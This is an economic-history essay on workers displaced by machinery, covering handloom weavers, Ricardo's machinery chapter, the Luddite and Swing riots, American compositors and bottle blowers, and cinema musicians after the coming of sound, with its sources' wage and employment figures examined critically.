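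A parliamentary committee measured the fall in weavers' income by the food it could buy. Around 1800 a weaver's weekly income bought 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat, an average of 281 pounds. By 1818–25 the average was 103. This is an odd measure because potatoes dominate it, but the fall is too large to be explained by the method. Maxwell seems to have misread the average when he told the Commons that a weaver in 1797 could buy 281 pounds of flour. Weavers were also working longer by the 1830s, up to sixteen hours a day, so their hourly pay fell further than their weekly pay.

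The small number of power looms is a problem for the usual explanation. Acemoglu and Johnson give 2,400 in Britain in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, figures that apparently come from the reports of an official commission on the weavers. An 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook gives lower figures of 5,732 looms around Manchester in 1821 and at least 10,000 in the whole country in 1823. Even by the higher count, the looms of 1820 could do the work of only about 20,000 good hand weavers, and there were 240,000 hand weavers. The looms of 1813 could do the work of a few thousand at most. Yet Acemoglu and Johnson's averages for the whole cotton industry imply that hand weavers' pay had already fallen to roughly 165d by 1815, which was about half of the total fall to 1820.

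*What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a 2026 summary of their research from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, attributes the collapse of 1800–20 to the spread of the power loom. The loom counts don't support that explanation for the years before 1815. *The Industrial Revolution* describes a strike of 10,000 weavers in 1813 and rules out machinery as the cause of their distress, because the power loom was still at an early stage.

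A growing supply of weavers explains the early fall in pay better than machines do. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of weavers rose by 30% while their pay fell by 59%. If machines had been taking much of their work, the number should have stalled. Weaving was easy to enter. John Bowring, an MP who sat on the committee that examined the weavers' petitions, told the Commons that an ordinary loom cost little and that newcomers learned to use it quickly, "especially the Irish". Women and children could learn too. *The Industrial Revolution* reports severe competition from Irish immigrants in the cotton districts of western Scotland. This evidence doesn't include the number of Irish weavers, so it can't show how much of the fall immigration caused.

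The end of the war in 1815 added to the supply of labour. Ricardo argued in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that discharged soldiers and sailors compete for work after a war and push wages down, though he gave no figures for weavers. Demobilisation may help explain why weavers' pay kept falling between 1815 and 1820, but it can't explain the fall during the war.

But easy entry only partly explains the fall in weavers' pay. New weavers would have stopped entering the trade once it paid no better than other unskilled work, yet by the middle of the nineteenth century building labourers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers. For pay to fall that far, demand for hand weaving had to shrink and weavers had to be unable or unwilling to leave.

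The power loom reduced demand for handloom weavers from the 1820s. Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, and their number grew fastest in 1824 and 1825, immediately before a slump. In 1827 the Commons' Select Committee on Emigration reported that the growing cotton trade had for some time absorbed nearly all the displaced weavers, until a downturn hit them at the same time as the machines. The committee saw little hope that a recovery would bring their work back (reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*, 2017).

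Comparisons between districts also suggest that power looms were affecting wages by this time. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a witness in the official reports of 1840 from an area with few power looms, where wages had been steady for years. He feared that the looms would soon lower them, as they had in neighbouring Gloucestershire. Weavers could suffer even where no machine competed with them directly. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that cotton weavers displaced by power looms overcrowded the linen trade before it used the machines.

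### Who lost and why so many stayed

Hand weavers were heavily concentrated in a few places. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* estimates that about 60,000 of the 150,000 people in east Lancashire were handloom weavers in the mid-1820s. The district had about 1% of Britain's population but roughly a quarter of the country's handloom weavers. If its share of jobs was similar to its share of population, its exposure ratio was above 20. In April 1826, when perhaps half to three-quarters of these weavers had too little work or none, crowds there spent four days destroying power looms.

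The losses also depended on where a weaver worked. *The Industrial Revolution* distinguishes the distressed weavers, who took yarn home, from those who worked handlooms in sheds attached to spinning mills and had little to complain of. Local historians at Cottontown say that manufacturers with power looms often kept some hand weavers but laid them off first when trade was bad. The workplace also mattered when Japanese silk factories adopted power looms in the early twentieth century. Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu (2025), in *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics*, found that factories that adopted the looms did not cut their female weavers, and that the net job losses came from low-wage, low-productivity plants that closed.

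British machines displaced weavers abroad as well. Bowring told the Commons that the United States had imported nearly 800,000 pieces of Indian cotton cloth in 1800 and fewer than 4,000 in 1830. He reported that many weavers around Dacca had starved and that most of the rest had turned to other work, mainly farming. He blamed the power loom alone, but until the 1820s British hand weavers made most of the competing cloth from machine-spun yarn, so machine spinning must also have been a cause.

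Britain's cotton industry had more hand weavers than factory workers until 1833. Staying at the hand loom made sense at first, because a hand weaver earned more than a mill worker until about 1815. After that the mills paid better but had few jobs. Power-loom weaving employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and employers preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Maxwell told the Commons that farming already had too many labourers and that unions in other trades kept weavers out. These obstacles were worst for older men. A man who took up the loom at 20 in 1800 had seen his pay collapse by the time he was 40, and he was 50 by the time the mills were expanding quickly.

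Weaving at home also used the labour of a whole family. Children wound bobbins, adolescents worked a second loom, and a wife could weave between household tasks. The historian E. P. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote at length, thought that weavers saw mill work as a loss of independence and status and resisted it until poverty forced them in. At least before the mid-1820s, their preferences probably mattered less than the shortage of mill jobs, which were too few for most of them.

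A family that already owned a loom could keep using it at little cost, and a small income was better than none. Many country weavers also rented a few acres and had paid the rent with their earnings from weaving, so giving up the loom could mean losing the land. Low pay even protected their jobs. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that by about 1840 wages for some kinds of cloth were so low that machines were unprofitable. This is Allen's argument in reverse, because cheap labour discouraged mechanisation and the weavers stayed poor.

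Young people kept entering the trade, unlike in Victorian bootmaking. One MP complained in 1835 that weavers added to their own competition by teaching their children to weave. Other weavers left, and Bowring's committee heard that many had bettered themselves by moving to power-loom mills. Thompson thought the trade disappeared because weavers died without successors, some of them prematurely from poverty. Later historians dispute his causes and dates, and according to the Open University piece, researchers have gathered surprisingly little data on the deaths. The trade was certainly slow to vanish. In June 1842 the Home Secretary confirmed severe distress among Burnley's hand weavers, according to Hansard, and Wood's series of hand weavers' wages runs to 1862.

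### What Parliament offered

Weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage long before the power loom became common. Committees rejected the idea unanimously in 1808 and again in 1811. The emigration committee of 1827 proposed raising £75,000 to settle about 1,200 families, some six or seven thousand people, in the North American colonies. Even if fully carried out, the scheme would have reached only a small fraction of the weavers.

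In 1835 a select committee recommended fixing minimum wages. It listed five causes of distress: machinery, wartime taxes, changes to the currency that made the taxes heavier, exports of British yarn to foreign weavers, and competition caused by low profits. Only 25 of its 67 members were present to vote on the report, and ten of those opposed it. When Maxwell asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill, he lost by 129 votes to 41.

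Opponents of the minimum wage bill objected on principle, chiefly in defence of freedom of contract, but they also had a practical argument. Joseph Hume pointed out that Parliament could make a manufacturer pay 6s. 6d. instead of 5s. 6d., but could not make the public pay more for the cloth. Bowring added that the bill would give "a new premium to the power-loom". In Allen's model, too, a higher price for hand weaving makes power looms more profitable. A minimum wage could have helped the weavers who kept their work while displacing the others faster.

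Direct compensation would have avoided that problem. William Gillon, an MP who supported the bill, noted that Parliament had just voted £20 million to the slave owners of the West Indies, and offered to second a motion for the same sum for the weavers, but the government did not propose one. Another speaker put the number of people who lived by weaving at 800,000. £20 million would have given each of them £25, nearly two years' income for someone earning 5s. 6d. a week.

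In July 1837 the Commons debated a request for a royal commission on the unemployed weavers. According to Hansard, supporters wanted the commission to report on possible relief. The commission, under the economist Nassau Senior, published its reports between 1839 and 1841. One of its members, William Hickson, called for national education and the repeal of the Corn Laws, which kept food prices high by restricting imports. *The Industrial Revolution* presents the best help for weavers as getting them out of a decaying trade, a task for charity more than for the state.

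### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo was the most prominent economist to change his mind about machinery in these years. In 1817 he rejected John Barton's argument that machines could reduce the demand for labour, and in 1819 he told the Commons that they did not. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles*, in which he admitted that he had been wrong and that replacing labour with machines was often "very injurious" to workers.

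David Ricardo explained that he had wrongly assumed a country's gross income rose whenever its net income did. By net income he meant profits and rents. Gross income also included the goods that supported workers, and a machine could raise net income while reducing gross income.

Ricardo illustrated this with a capitalist who has £20,000. He keeps £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 on wages. His workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves him a profit of £2,000 to consume. The next year he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce necessaries worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the necessaries and still has capital worth £20,000, but only £5,500 of it is available for wages, 58% less than before. From then on, the machine and the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year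 for his profit to stay at £2,000.

The example needs unusual conditions. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, worked out assumptions under which all its numbers hold. In their main version, the economy is not growing and the machine suits only one quality of land, so any extra output goes to landlords as rent. Jobs can then return if the landlords spend that rent on goods that need a lot of labour, but replacing all the lost jobs would require rents to rise by seven and a half times their original total. They add that such strict assumptions isolate the effect and do not show that it is rare.

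Ricardo qualified this conclusion. He wrote that inventions usually arrive gradually and mostly affect how people invest new savings, without pulling capital out of its existing uses. Cheaper goods would also make it easier to save, and the savings would in time provide work for more people. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and provide no work at home. Yet he also wrote that workers' belief that machines often harmed them was not based on "prejudice and error".

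Readers have therefore drawn opposite lessons from Ricardo's chapter. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Thomas Malthus and J. R. McCulloch took it as support for working-class opposition to machines, while John Stuart Mill and, much later, John Hicks found in it the answer to that opposition. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), treated Ricardo's example as one of only two cases in which machinery could lower the general wage level. The other was a machine that used up more of the goods workers lived on than it produced. The disagreement is largely about time, since readers concerned with the workers who lose their jobs will give most weight to the example, and those concerned with the economy decades later will give more to the qualifications.

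Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. He entered Parliament in 1819, the year troops broke up a huge reform meeting in Manchester that was closely linked to the weavers' grievances, and he served on a committee on poor relief. The timing fits, but nobody has found a statement from him that confirms it. His example also only loosely resembles the weavers' case. In it, workers lose their jobs because their employer spends wage money on a machine. The hand weavers' pay collapsed while their numbers were still rising, and the mills that later undercut them mostly belonged to people other than their employers.

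One of his closing remarks is closer to what happened in weaving. "Machinery and labour are in constant competition," he wrote, and employers often cannot use a machine until wages rise. *The Machinery Question* objects to treating this remark as the core of the chapter, because it concerns the causes of mechanisation rather than its effects. As an explanation of those causes, the remark anticipates Allen's argument by almost two centuries.

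## Cloth finishers, farm threshers and machine breaking, 1800–1835

While handloom weavers were losing their livelihoods, machines also displaced the croppers, who finished woollen cloth, and the farm labourers who threshed grain by hand in winter. Croppers broke machines in the Luddite attacks of 1812, and labourers did so in the Captain Swing riots of 1830. The government responded to both with soldiers and death sentences. Economists have used records of the 1830 riots to estimate how far threshing machines caused them, but riots are less useful for judging how much workers lost.

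### Croppers and the shearing frame

A cropper raised the nap, the loose fibres on the surface of woollen cloth, and cut it level to leave the cloth smooth. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, describes hand shears that weighed 40 or 50 pounds. The gig mill mechanised raising the nap, and the shearing frame mechanised cutting it. The frame needed a less skilled worker, though Binfield thinks its cloth was never as good as hand-cropped cloth. One early frame did the work of four croppers, according to Songs from the Age of Steam, a website on industrial history.

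Croppers had one of the strongest craft unions outside London, and for a time the law supported them. A sixteenth-century statute banned gig mills, although *The Industrial Revolution* notes that nobody was sure whether the new machines were the kind it banned. Parliament repealed the old regulations in 1809. According to *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006), a few large Yorkshire manufacturers then installed shearing frames, and when trade slumped, small workshops reluctantly bought them too because hand finishing cost more.

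Cloth-dressers in and around Leeds reported in a petition of February 1817, printed in Hansard, that Yorkshire had gone from five gig mills and about 100 pairs of machine-driven shears in 1806 to 72 gig mills and 1,462 pairs of shears by 1817. Of the 3,378 workers they counted, 1,170 had no work, 1,445 had some and 763 had full employment. Those with some work earned an average of no more than five to ten shillings a week.

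Attrition could not have absorbed a change this fast. If 3% of croppers had left the trade each year, about a quarter would have gone in ten years, but more than three-quarters of those in the count lacked full work. The slump after 1815, which hurt the whole woollen trade, was also a cause. The petitioners had a reason to stress their losses, because they wanted Parliament to restrict the machines. They insisted that machines finished cloth no better and no more cheaply than hand workers, which is hard to believe given that manufacturers had risked attack to install them.

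The petitioners also complained that the law barred them from taking their skills abroad. Lord Lascelles, who presented the petition, held out little hope on either point. Henry Brougham, another MP, thought it unwise and impractical to restrict machinery but very hard on the men to stop them emigrating. He added that workers displaced from one trade could no longer find work in others. The House took no action, and by the 1820s few croppers could find work in the woollen industry, according to Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*.

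### Framework knitters and cheap stockings

The first Luddites were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire and neighbouring counties, and their complaint was different. They made stockings on a hand-powered frame that William Lee had invented in 1589 and, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, had barely been improved since. Most rented their frames and owed the rent even when they had no work. Randall explains that outside investors had bought frames to rent out, which brought more people into the trade shortly before demand fell, and piece rates dropped.

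Some hosiers, the merchants who employed the knitters, were also using wide frames to make flat cloth that workers cut up and sewed into stockings. Knitters had long accepted wide frames for other goods, but they thought these "cut-ups" were shoddy and would ruin the trade's reputation. The work took less skill, so hosiers could give it to women and apprentices. The Duke of Newcastle reported that women were taking men's places, so some knitters did lose work, though more to cheaper workers than to a machine that did the knitting for them.

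The knitters chose their targets accordingly. Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that early in 1811, men in the village of Arnold removed a part from each offending frame and left the parts in local churches until the hosiers agreed to fair terms. That November, attackers at Bulwell smashed a hosier's wide frames and left his ordinary ones alone. The attacks eased when some hosiers raised their rates, then resumed when others refused to pay. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of protest "collective bargaining by riot".

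### Soldiers and the gallows

Croppers near Huddersfield began breaking shearing frames in February 1812. In one workshop they destroyed a frame that the owner had already dismantled out of fear, but left his hand shears undamaged. By early April most small workshops had lost their frames or taken them down. Large mills were much harder to attack. At Rawfolds mill on 12 April, the owner and a guard of soldiers fired on the crowd from behind stone barricades, and two attackers died of their wounds. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall.

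By then Parliament had raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Randall thinks the new law did little to secure convictions, because informers would not give evidence that might hang a neighbour. Soldiers and spies had more effect. One historian Randall cites says perhaps 35,000 soldiers and militia were available in the three disturbed regions. The movement ended with mass hangings in January 1813. According to Spartacus Educational, 17 people were hanged at York.

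The attacks stopped partly because of repression, but Binfield points out that food prices had also eased, some employers had made concessions and the government had withdrawn the wartime trade restrictions that shut British cloth out of foreign markets. The shearing frames remained, which suggests that machinery alone had not driven the croppers to violence.

### Threshing as winter work

Threshing loosens the grain from the husk. Until the end of the eighteenth century, English labourers spent the winter in barns beating the crop with flails. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, cite an estimate that this work supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. A Canterbury landowner said that in his parish, which had no machines, at least fifteen men had work in the barns until May. In villages where women had already lost their winter spinning, a family could lose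 its second source of winter income when a threshing machine arrived.

Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and broke down often, and farmers bought them in larger numbers only after 1810. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold and a water-driven one tenfold. With a horse-driven machine, ten men could thresh in four weeks what had previously taken them twenty. Farmers could also replace the men with women and boys, who worked alongside the horses. Cheaper threshing could hardly increase the amount of threshing to be done, because that depended on the size of the harvest.

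The journalist William Cobbett changed his mind about machinery in these years, as Ricardo did. In 1816 he told the Luddites that employers would use the wages they saved to hire labour elsewhere. By 1831, Griffin reports, he was asking whether it was better for a parish's own labourers to do the threshing or for "iron-founders, machine-makers and horses".

Parish replies to the Poor Law Commission, which also recorded the loss of spinning, show how threshing machines affected men's work. Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6% in parishes with the machines and 5.5% elsewhere. These figures are probably the rise in unemployment from summer to winter, because their table gives averages of 12.8% in winter and 6.7% in summer. Summer unemployment was no higher in parishes with machines, as one would expect if the machines took away a winter job.

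Labourers had broken threshing machines in East Anglia in 1816 and again in 1822. In 1816, food was expensive and hundreds of thousands of discharged soldiers were looking for work. Some farmers sympathised with the labourers. Small farmers could not afford the machines and had to compete with large farmers who could, and one small farmer bribed labourers to break a machine in his district.

### The Captain Swing riots

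On 24 August 1830 about two dozen men destroyed a threshing machine at Wingmore in Kent, after a gang had warned local farmers to stop using such machines. The court sentenced the first offenders to four days in gaol, although it could have transported them for seven years. Griffin argues that labourers elsewhere took this as a vindication. Over the next two years rioters in 45 counties carried out more than 3,000 attacks, many of them arson, and in the second half of 1830 they attacked 514 threshing machines. They also demanded higher wages, lower tithes and the abolition of workhouses, and some sent threatening letters signed "Swing". The army restored order and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the government carried out only a few.

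To find out whether threshing machines caused the riots, Caprettini and Voth first located the machines. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for the phrase "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or rent with its machine, and others listed a manufacturer's customers. They added machines mentioned in official farming surveys, then matched all the machines to riots across 9,674 parishes.

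Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes where a threshing machine had been advertised and 13.6% of the others. After allowing for population density, the share of farm workers and distance from the first riot, each additional advertised machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 per parish. But farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. The advertisements also missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them.

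Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for an instrument, something that affected how many machines a parish had but affected riots in no other way. They chose soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. In their main comparison, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with no heavy soil, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, then

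riots per machine = 0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too large to take literally. The data contain about 600 machines, which would imply some 3,800 riots, more than took place. Much of the excess probably arises because each machine in the data stands for several that nobody advertised. If the advertisements recorded one machine in nine, as the 36 parishes out of 320 suggest, the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still large.

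The result also depends on wheat parishes having no other reason to riot. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes on heavy and light soils had similar poor relief, population density and shares of land under cereals, and had seen similar unrest before 1830. That is good evidence, but the poor harvest of 1830 could have hit wheat parishes harder, and a smaller crop means less threshing by any method. The study is strong evidence that machines contributed to the riots, but weaker evidence of how much they contributed.

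The link between machines and riots was much weaker where labourers had other ways to support themselves. It was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to one of 15 manufacturing centres as in the more distant half. It was also weaker where enclosure had removed less of the common land, presumably because labourers could still keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on the smaller samples.

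### What riots reveal about losses

Both episodes fit the idea that losses were concentrated. Croppers attacked frames mainly around Huddersfield and Leeds, where their trade was based, and labourers rioted most in the wheat counties of the south and east, as winter approached. But the riots also spread by example. Parishes closer to the first riot had more riots, whether or not they had machines. So did densely populated parishes, where it was easier to gather a crowd.

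Places without riots are even harder to interpret. Nearly three-quarters of parishes with a known threshing machine had no riot, and Griffin notes that some had used machines for decades without collective opposition. Labourers near the manufacturing towns may have lost just as much threshing work but moved away instead of rioting. Some rioters had themselves lost nothing to the machines. Neither of the men who died after the attack on Rawfolds, for example, worked in the woollen trade.

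Protest also depends on workers' ability to organise. Hand spinners had outnumbered the cloth-dressers (croppers) in the Leeds petition by roughly two hundred to one, but the croppers, who had a union and worked close together, alarmed the government far more.

Poor relief may also have mattered. In an American Economic Association summary of the study, Voth argues that societies need welfare systems to support workers who lose out to new technology. England already had parish relief in 1830, and labourers' anger at how parishes ran it contributed to the riots. Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to separate that anger from the effect of the machines, so their study can't show whether more generous relief would have prevented the violence.

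### Whether machine breaking delayed the machines

Croppers delayed the machines only briefly, if at all. Randall found that small Yorkshire workshops did not reinstall their frames in 1812, but the large mills kept using theirs, and within five years the county had nearly fifteen times as many machine-driven shears as in 1806. In East Anglia, threshing machines were more common in 1822 than at the time of the 1816 riots.

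The Swing riots may have had a longer effect. An earlier working-paper version of Caprettini and Voth's study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. Fear of further attacks could explain this. Many of these areas were also far from industry, so cheap labour could be the reason, as with power looms in Ulster.

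The clearest delay was in Wiltshire, where most manufacturers held off buying gig mills and shearing frames for several years after cloth workers burned mills and struck against gig mills in 1802. Schneider and Vipond cite research suggesting that such local delays contributed to later industrial decline. If that happened in Wiltshire, its cloth finishers kept their work for a few more years and then lost it to competitors elsewhere in the country.

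## Printers, bottle blowers, telegraphers and theatre musicians, 1885–1940

Between about 1890 and 1924, machines took over most of the work of skilled American compositors, who set type by hand, and glass bottle blowers. Both trades had powerful unions, which bargained over the machines instead of breaking them. Most compositors stayed in printing, many of them operating the new typesetting machines. Only about one in eight of the skilled bottle-making jobs of 1905 survived. Theatre musicians and Morse telegraphers lost much of their work in the 1920s and early 1930s, and many of the musicians had to look for new jobs during the Depression.

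### Hand compositors and the Linotype

Until the late 1880s a compositor picked metal letters out of a case one at a time, arranged them in lines, and put every letter back after printing. The Linotype had a keyboard, and each key released a small brass mould for one character. When the moulds filled a line, the machine cast the line in molten metal as one solid piece (a "type bar" in the period description reproduced by Today in Science History) and sent the moulds back for reuse. An operator could set at least four times as much type in an hour as a hand compositor.

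Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, estimated how much hand typesetting the Linotype could have replaced. About 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904. If each did the work of four hand compositors, together they did the work of 30,000. Many ran two or three shifts, which raises the figure to 45,000. Operators worked eight hours a day, while hand compositors had worked about ten, which lowers it to 36,000. The machines needed roughly 11,000 operators, so if the amount of printing had not increased, about 25,000 people in a trade of roughly 100,000 would have lost their jobs.

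The actual loss was far smaller. An 1895 count in fifteen New York offices found that 293 Linotypes had cut the number of printers from 1,512 to 968, fewer than two per machine. The count gives no later figure for the 396 substitutes at those offices, so the loss may have been larger. But employers put their own compositors on the machines, and cheap typesetting soon led publishers to set more type. Newspapers stopped buying ready-made columns on printing plates, and editors became more willing to discard text that compositors had already set. From about 1897, competition between publishers made newspapers longer, and demand for printers grew faster than the machines could replace them.

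This growth happened to create work for compositors, who set a page once, however many copies the press prints. Barnett points out that if publishers had instead cut prices and sold more copies of the same pages, the extra work would have gone to pressmen.

Most of the hardship came in 1894–96, when business was depressed and the manufacturer built more than 2,700 Linotypes, over twice as many as in all earlier years combined. The printers who could not find work were chiefly older men who could not type fast enough. Many had spent their careers setting plain text, so they could not easily move to other printing jobs. Some went to small towns where printers still set type by hand, and others left the trade. Those who learned the machine did well. By 1904 an operator in one of the ten largest cities earned slightly more for eight hours' work than a hand compositor had earned for ten in 1891.

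Women got few of the new jobs. They held about 15% of American printing and compositing jobs in 1900 but only 5% of the operators' jobs in 1904. The labour economist John Commons thought the union had kept them out. Barnett thought employers preferred trained printers, and his evidence is good. Employers in several cities tried unskilled operators and gave up, and even non-union offices put printers on the machines. But many women were trained compositors too, so a preference for skill does not explain why so few of them became operators, unless they worked mainly in offices without machines.

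### Glass blowers and the automatic bottle machine

A team of seven, called a "shop", made bottles by hand. Two men took turns gathering molten glass on a pipe and blowing it into an iron mould, a third man shaped the neck, and four boys opened the moulds, cleaned the pipes and carried the bottles. In 1898 factories began to use a semi-automatic machine that pressed the neck into shape and blew the rest with compressed air. Skilled workers still had to gather the glass and operate the machine, which at first made only jars and wide-mouthed bottles. Americans were buying more bottles of nearly every kind, so most jar blowers could switch to making other bottles, and the number of hand blowers rose from about 6,000 in 1897 to 9,000 in 1905.

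Michael Owens, a bottle blower by trade, invented the machine that ended this growth. It sucked the right amount of glass straight from the furnace tank and formed the bottle without skilled help. In 1906 his company put the labour cost of a gross (144) of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, against $1.47 by hand. By 1917 improvements had nearly tripled the machine's daily output, and one machine made as many bottles as 54 hand blowers.

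Demand for bottles could not grow enough to make up for the labour saved. Barnett estimates that each worker on the latest Owens machines did the work of eighteen hand blowers, so sales would have had to grow eighteenfold to keep everyone at work. American bottle production roughly doubled between 1904 and 1917, mainly because people had come to prefer food and drink in glass for hygiene. A bottle is a small part of the price of a beer, so cheaper bottles sell very little extra beer. Bottle prices also fell by only about 15% between 1905 and 1914, because the Owens company licensed its machines to a few chosen manufacturers, who preferred high margins to a price war. Licensing helped the blowers for a while by slowing the spread of the machine, but it also prevented the lower prices that might have created more work.

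The jobs disappeared in steps, as engineers adapted the machine to one kind of bottle after another. Union factories had 9,627 skilled workers in 1907 and 7,005 two years later. The number recovered to 7,703 by 1913, then fell to about 4,000 in 1917, by which time the machine could also make small, light bottles. Attrition cannot account for this decline. If 3% of the 1907 workforce had left each year without being replaced, about 7,100 would have remained in 1917, and in fact apprentices kept joining for several years. By 1924 the industry had about 1,000 hand blowers and 300 skilled machine operators, plus 1,500 lower-paid attendants. Part of the later fall was due to Prohibition, which cut bottle production by about a quarter.

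Manufacturers complained of a shortage of blowers even in the worst years. A man who had made only beer bottles often could not make medicine bottles well enough. The factories were also scattered across the country, so when a factory installed Owens machines, its blowers usually had to move to find similar work. Many gave up the trade instead because they had a house or family in the town.

Blowers who stayed in the trade fell behind other workers. A blower earned about $7 a day in 1905, $6 in 1917 and $7 again in 1924, while most American wages more than doubled between 1907 and 1924. Working blowers also helped to support unemployed ones. In 1909 the union took 6% of its working members' earnings, and by August it had paid out $266,000, at $7 a week for married men and $5 for single men.

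The machines also eliminated about nine-tenths of the 8,000 or more helpers' jobs. This loss of some 7,000 jobs was about as large as the net fall in the number of skilled and semi-skilled workers. Most of the helpers were boys, and Barnett says little about them because his subject was skill. Their work was hot and badly paid, but it had been their way into one of the best-paid manual trades in the country.

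### What decided the outcome

Barnett counted the loss of skill as well as the loss of jobs. By his definition, a blower who stayed at work for less pay because of a machine had also suffered a loss, equal to the extra wages his skill would otherwise have earned. He named five conditions that determine how large this loss is:

- how quickly the machine spreads
- how easily workers can move within the trade
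- how much a lower price raises sales
- how many workers the machine can replace
- how useful the old skill is alongside or on the new machine

His other cases included the stone planer, which smoothed and shaped building stone.

| Machine | Hand workers matched by one machine worker | Extra sales from lower prices | Use of the old skill on the machine | Skilled workers displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
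| Linotype | 4 | Large, after about 1897 | Nearly all of it | Few, mostly older |
| Stone planer | 8 | No overall growth; concrete and terracotta took the business | Some, but few stonecutters became operators | About half |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | About 2 at first, later 4 | Small | Part of it | Few before 1905 |
| Owens bottle machine | 18 | Small | None | More than half by 1917 |

He concluded that the size and speed of the mechanical change mattered most. Growing demand and worker mobility could reduce the harm from a moderate change, as in printing, but were unlikely to help much when a machine was as productive as the Owens.

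The stone planer took about seven years to spread through its trade and the Linotype about ten, although Say had written that machines spread slowly and the British economist J. S. Nicholson had made this almost a law in 1878. Of the machines Barnett studied, only the Linotype clearly brought back as many jobs in its trade as it had removed while the displaced workers could still benefit. Many economists had assumed that cheaper goods would normally have this effect.

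Slow adoption of new machinery helps workers only if the trade stops recruiting. Bottle factories kept taking apprentices because, until 1913, an apprentice earned half a qualified blower's piece rate and after a year made about as many bottles. Barnett thought that reforming this system earlier would have kept a thousand or more young men out of a dying trade. As a result, both established blowers and later recruits lost out, though a ban on new apprentices would have spared the recruits.

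### How much the unions could do

The printers' union accepted the Linotype and insisted that only trained printers operate it. Local branches agreed to lower pay while members learned, and some bought or rented machines for them to practise on. The union kept apprentices off the machines until the last weeks of their training, which reserved the new jobs for displaced men. In several cities it also limited members to five days' work a week so that others could work the remaining days.

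Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the printers' good fortune to the strength of their union. Barnett disagreed, because non-union employers had also chosen printers as operators for their own profit. He thought the union's achievement was giving its members the chance to prove they were the best operators.

Resisting the machines worked badly. Chicago's stonecutters stopped every planer in the city in June 1899, but the machines were back after a building strike the next year. One of the two glassworkers' unions effectively demanded that jars cost as much to make by machine as by hand, and the patent owner responded by licensing non-union factories. Cutting the price of hand work worked no better. The bottle blowers accepted a 45% cut on fruit jars in 1898 to help an employer compete with machines, and he installed machines the following year.

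Barnett concluded that unions could do little to limit how many workers a machine displaced, though they could often protect the wages of those who remained. But all the trades he studied had strong unions, so he could not compare them with a trade that had none. His evidence shows that unions could not save the blowers' jobs. It is less convincing on how the older compositors or the learners would have fared if employers had chosen the operators without the union.

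### Sound film and theatre musicians

Film had created many of the jobs it later destroyed. According to International Musician (1931), the magazine of the musicians' union, early cinemas tried showing silent pictures without music, but the result was too drab, and cinemas became a large employer of musicians. Most cinemas hired between one and seven players, and the grandest had orchestras of 50 or more.

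From 1926, studios supplied films with synchronized music, recorded on a disc or on the film strip. One recording made in Hollywood could replace the musicians in every theatre that showed the film. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (August 1931) reported that the United States had 140 sound projectors in August 1927, and that 13,128 of its 21,993 cinemas had sound by January 1931.

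Musicians in work paid 2% of their income into a union fund, which gives an unusually good count of those employed. In 1928–29, 19,780 theatre musicians paid in, followed by 13,860 the next year and 9,795 in 1930–31. The Bureau attributed the entire fall, about half, to sound. That probably overstates the effect of sound, because theatres were also dropping live variety acts, and the orchestras that accompanied them, to save money as the Depression reduced their audiences. On the other hand, the count misses the earliest losses because it starts after the first theatres had dismissed their players.

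The large cinema chains claimed that sound had created more jobs for projectionists than it had taken from musicians, but a survey of Washington, D.C., in the November 1931 issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* suggests that they confused promotions with new jobs. Sound projectors needed more skilled attention, and in most unionised theatres two licensed operators replaced one operator and a boy. Washington's theatres for white audiences had 69 operators and 34 assistants before sound and 107 operators afterwards, a gain of only four jobs. The assistants benefited, as their weekly pay rose from about $15 to at least $40. The musicians did not, because the two unions had no arrangement for moving people from the orchestra pit to the projection booth.

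The Bureau chose Washington because it thought the Depression had affected the city less than any other of its size. The musicians' losses there came almost at once, under an agreement between the union and the theatre owners that took effect in October 1930.

| Washington theatres | Permanent musicians before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest, with live shows | 78 | 61 | 22% |
| Other theatres for white audiences | 92 | 9 | 90% |
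| Theatres for Black audiences | 23 | 2 | 91% |

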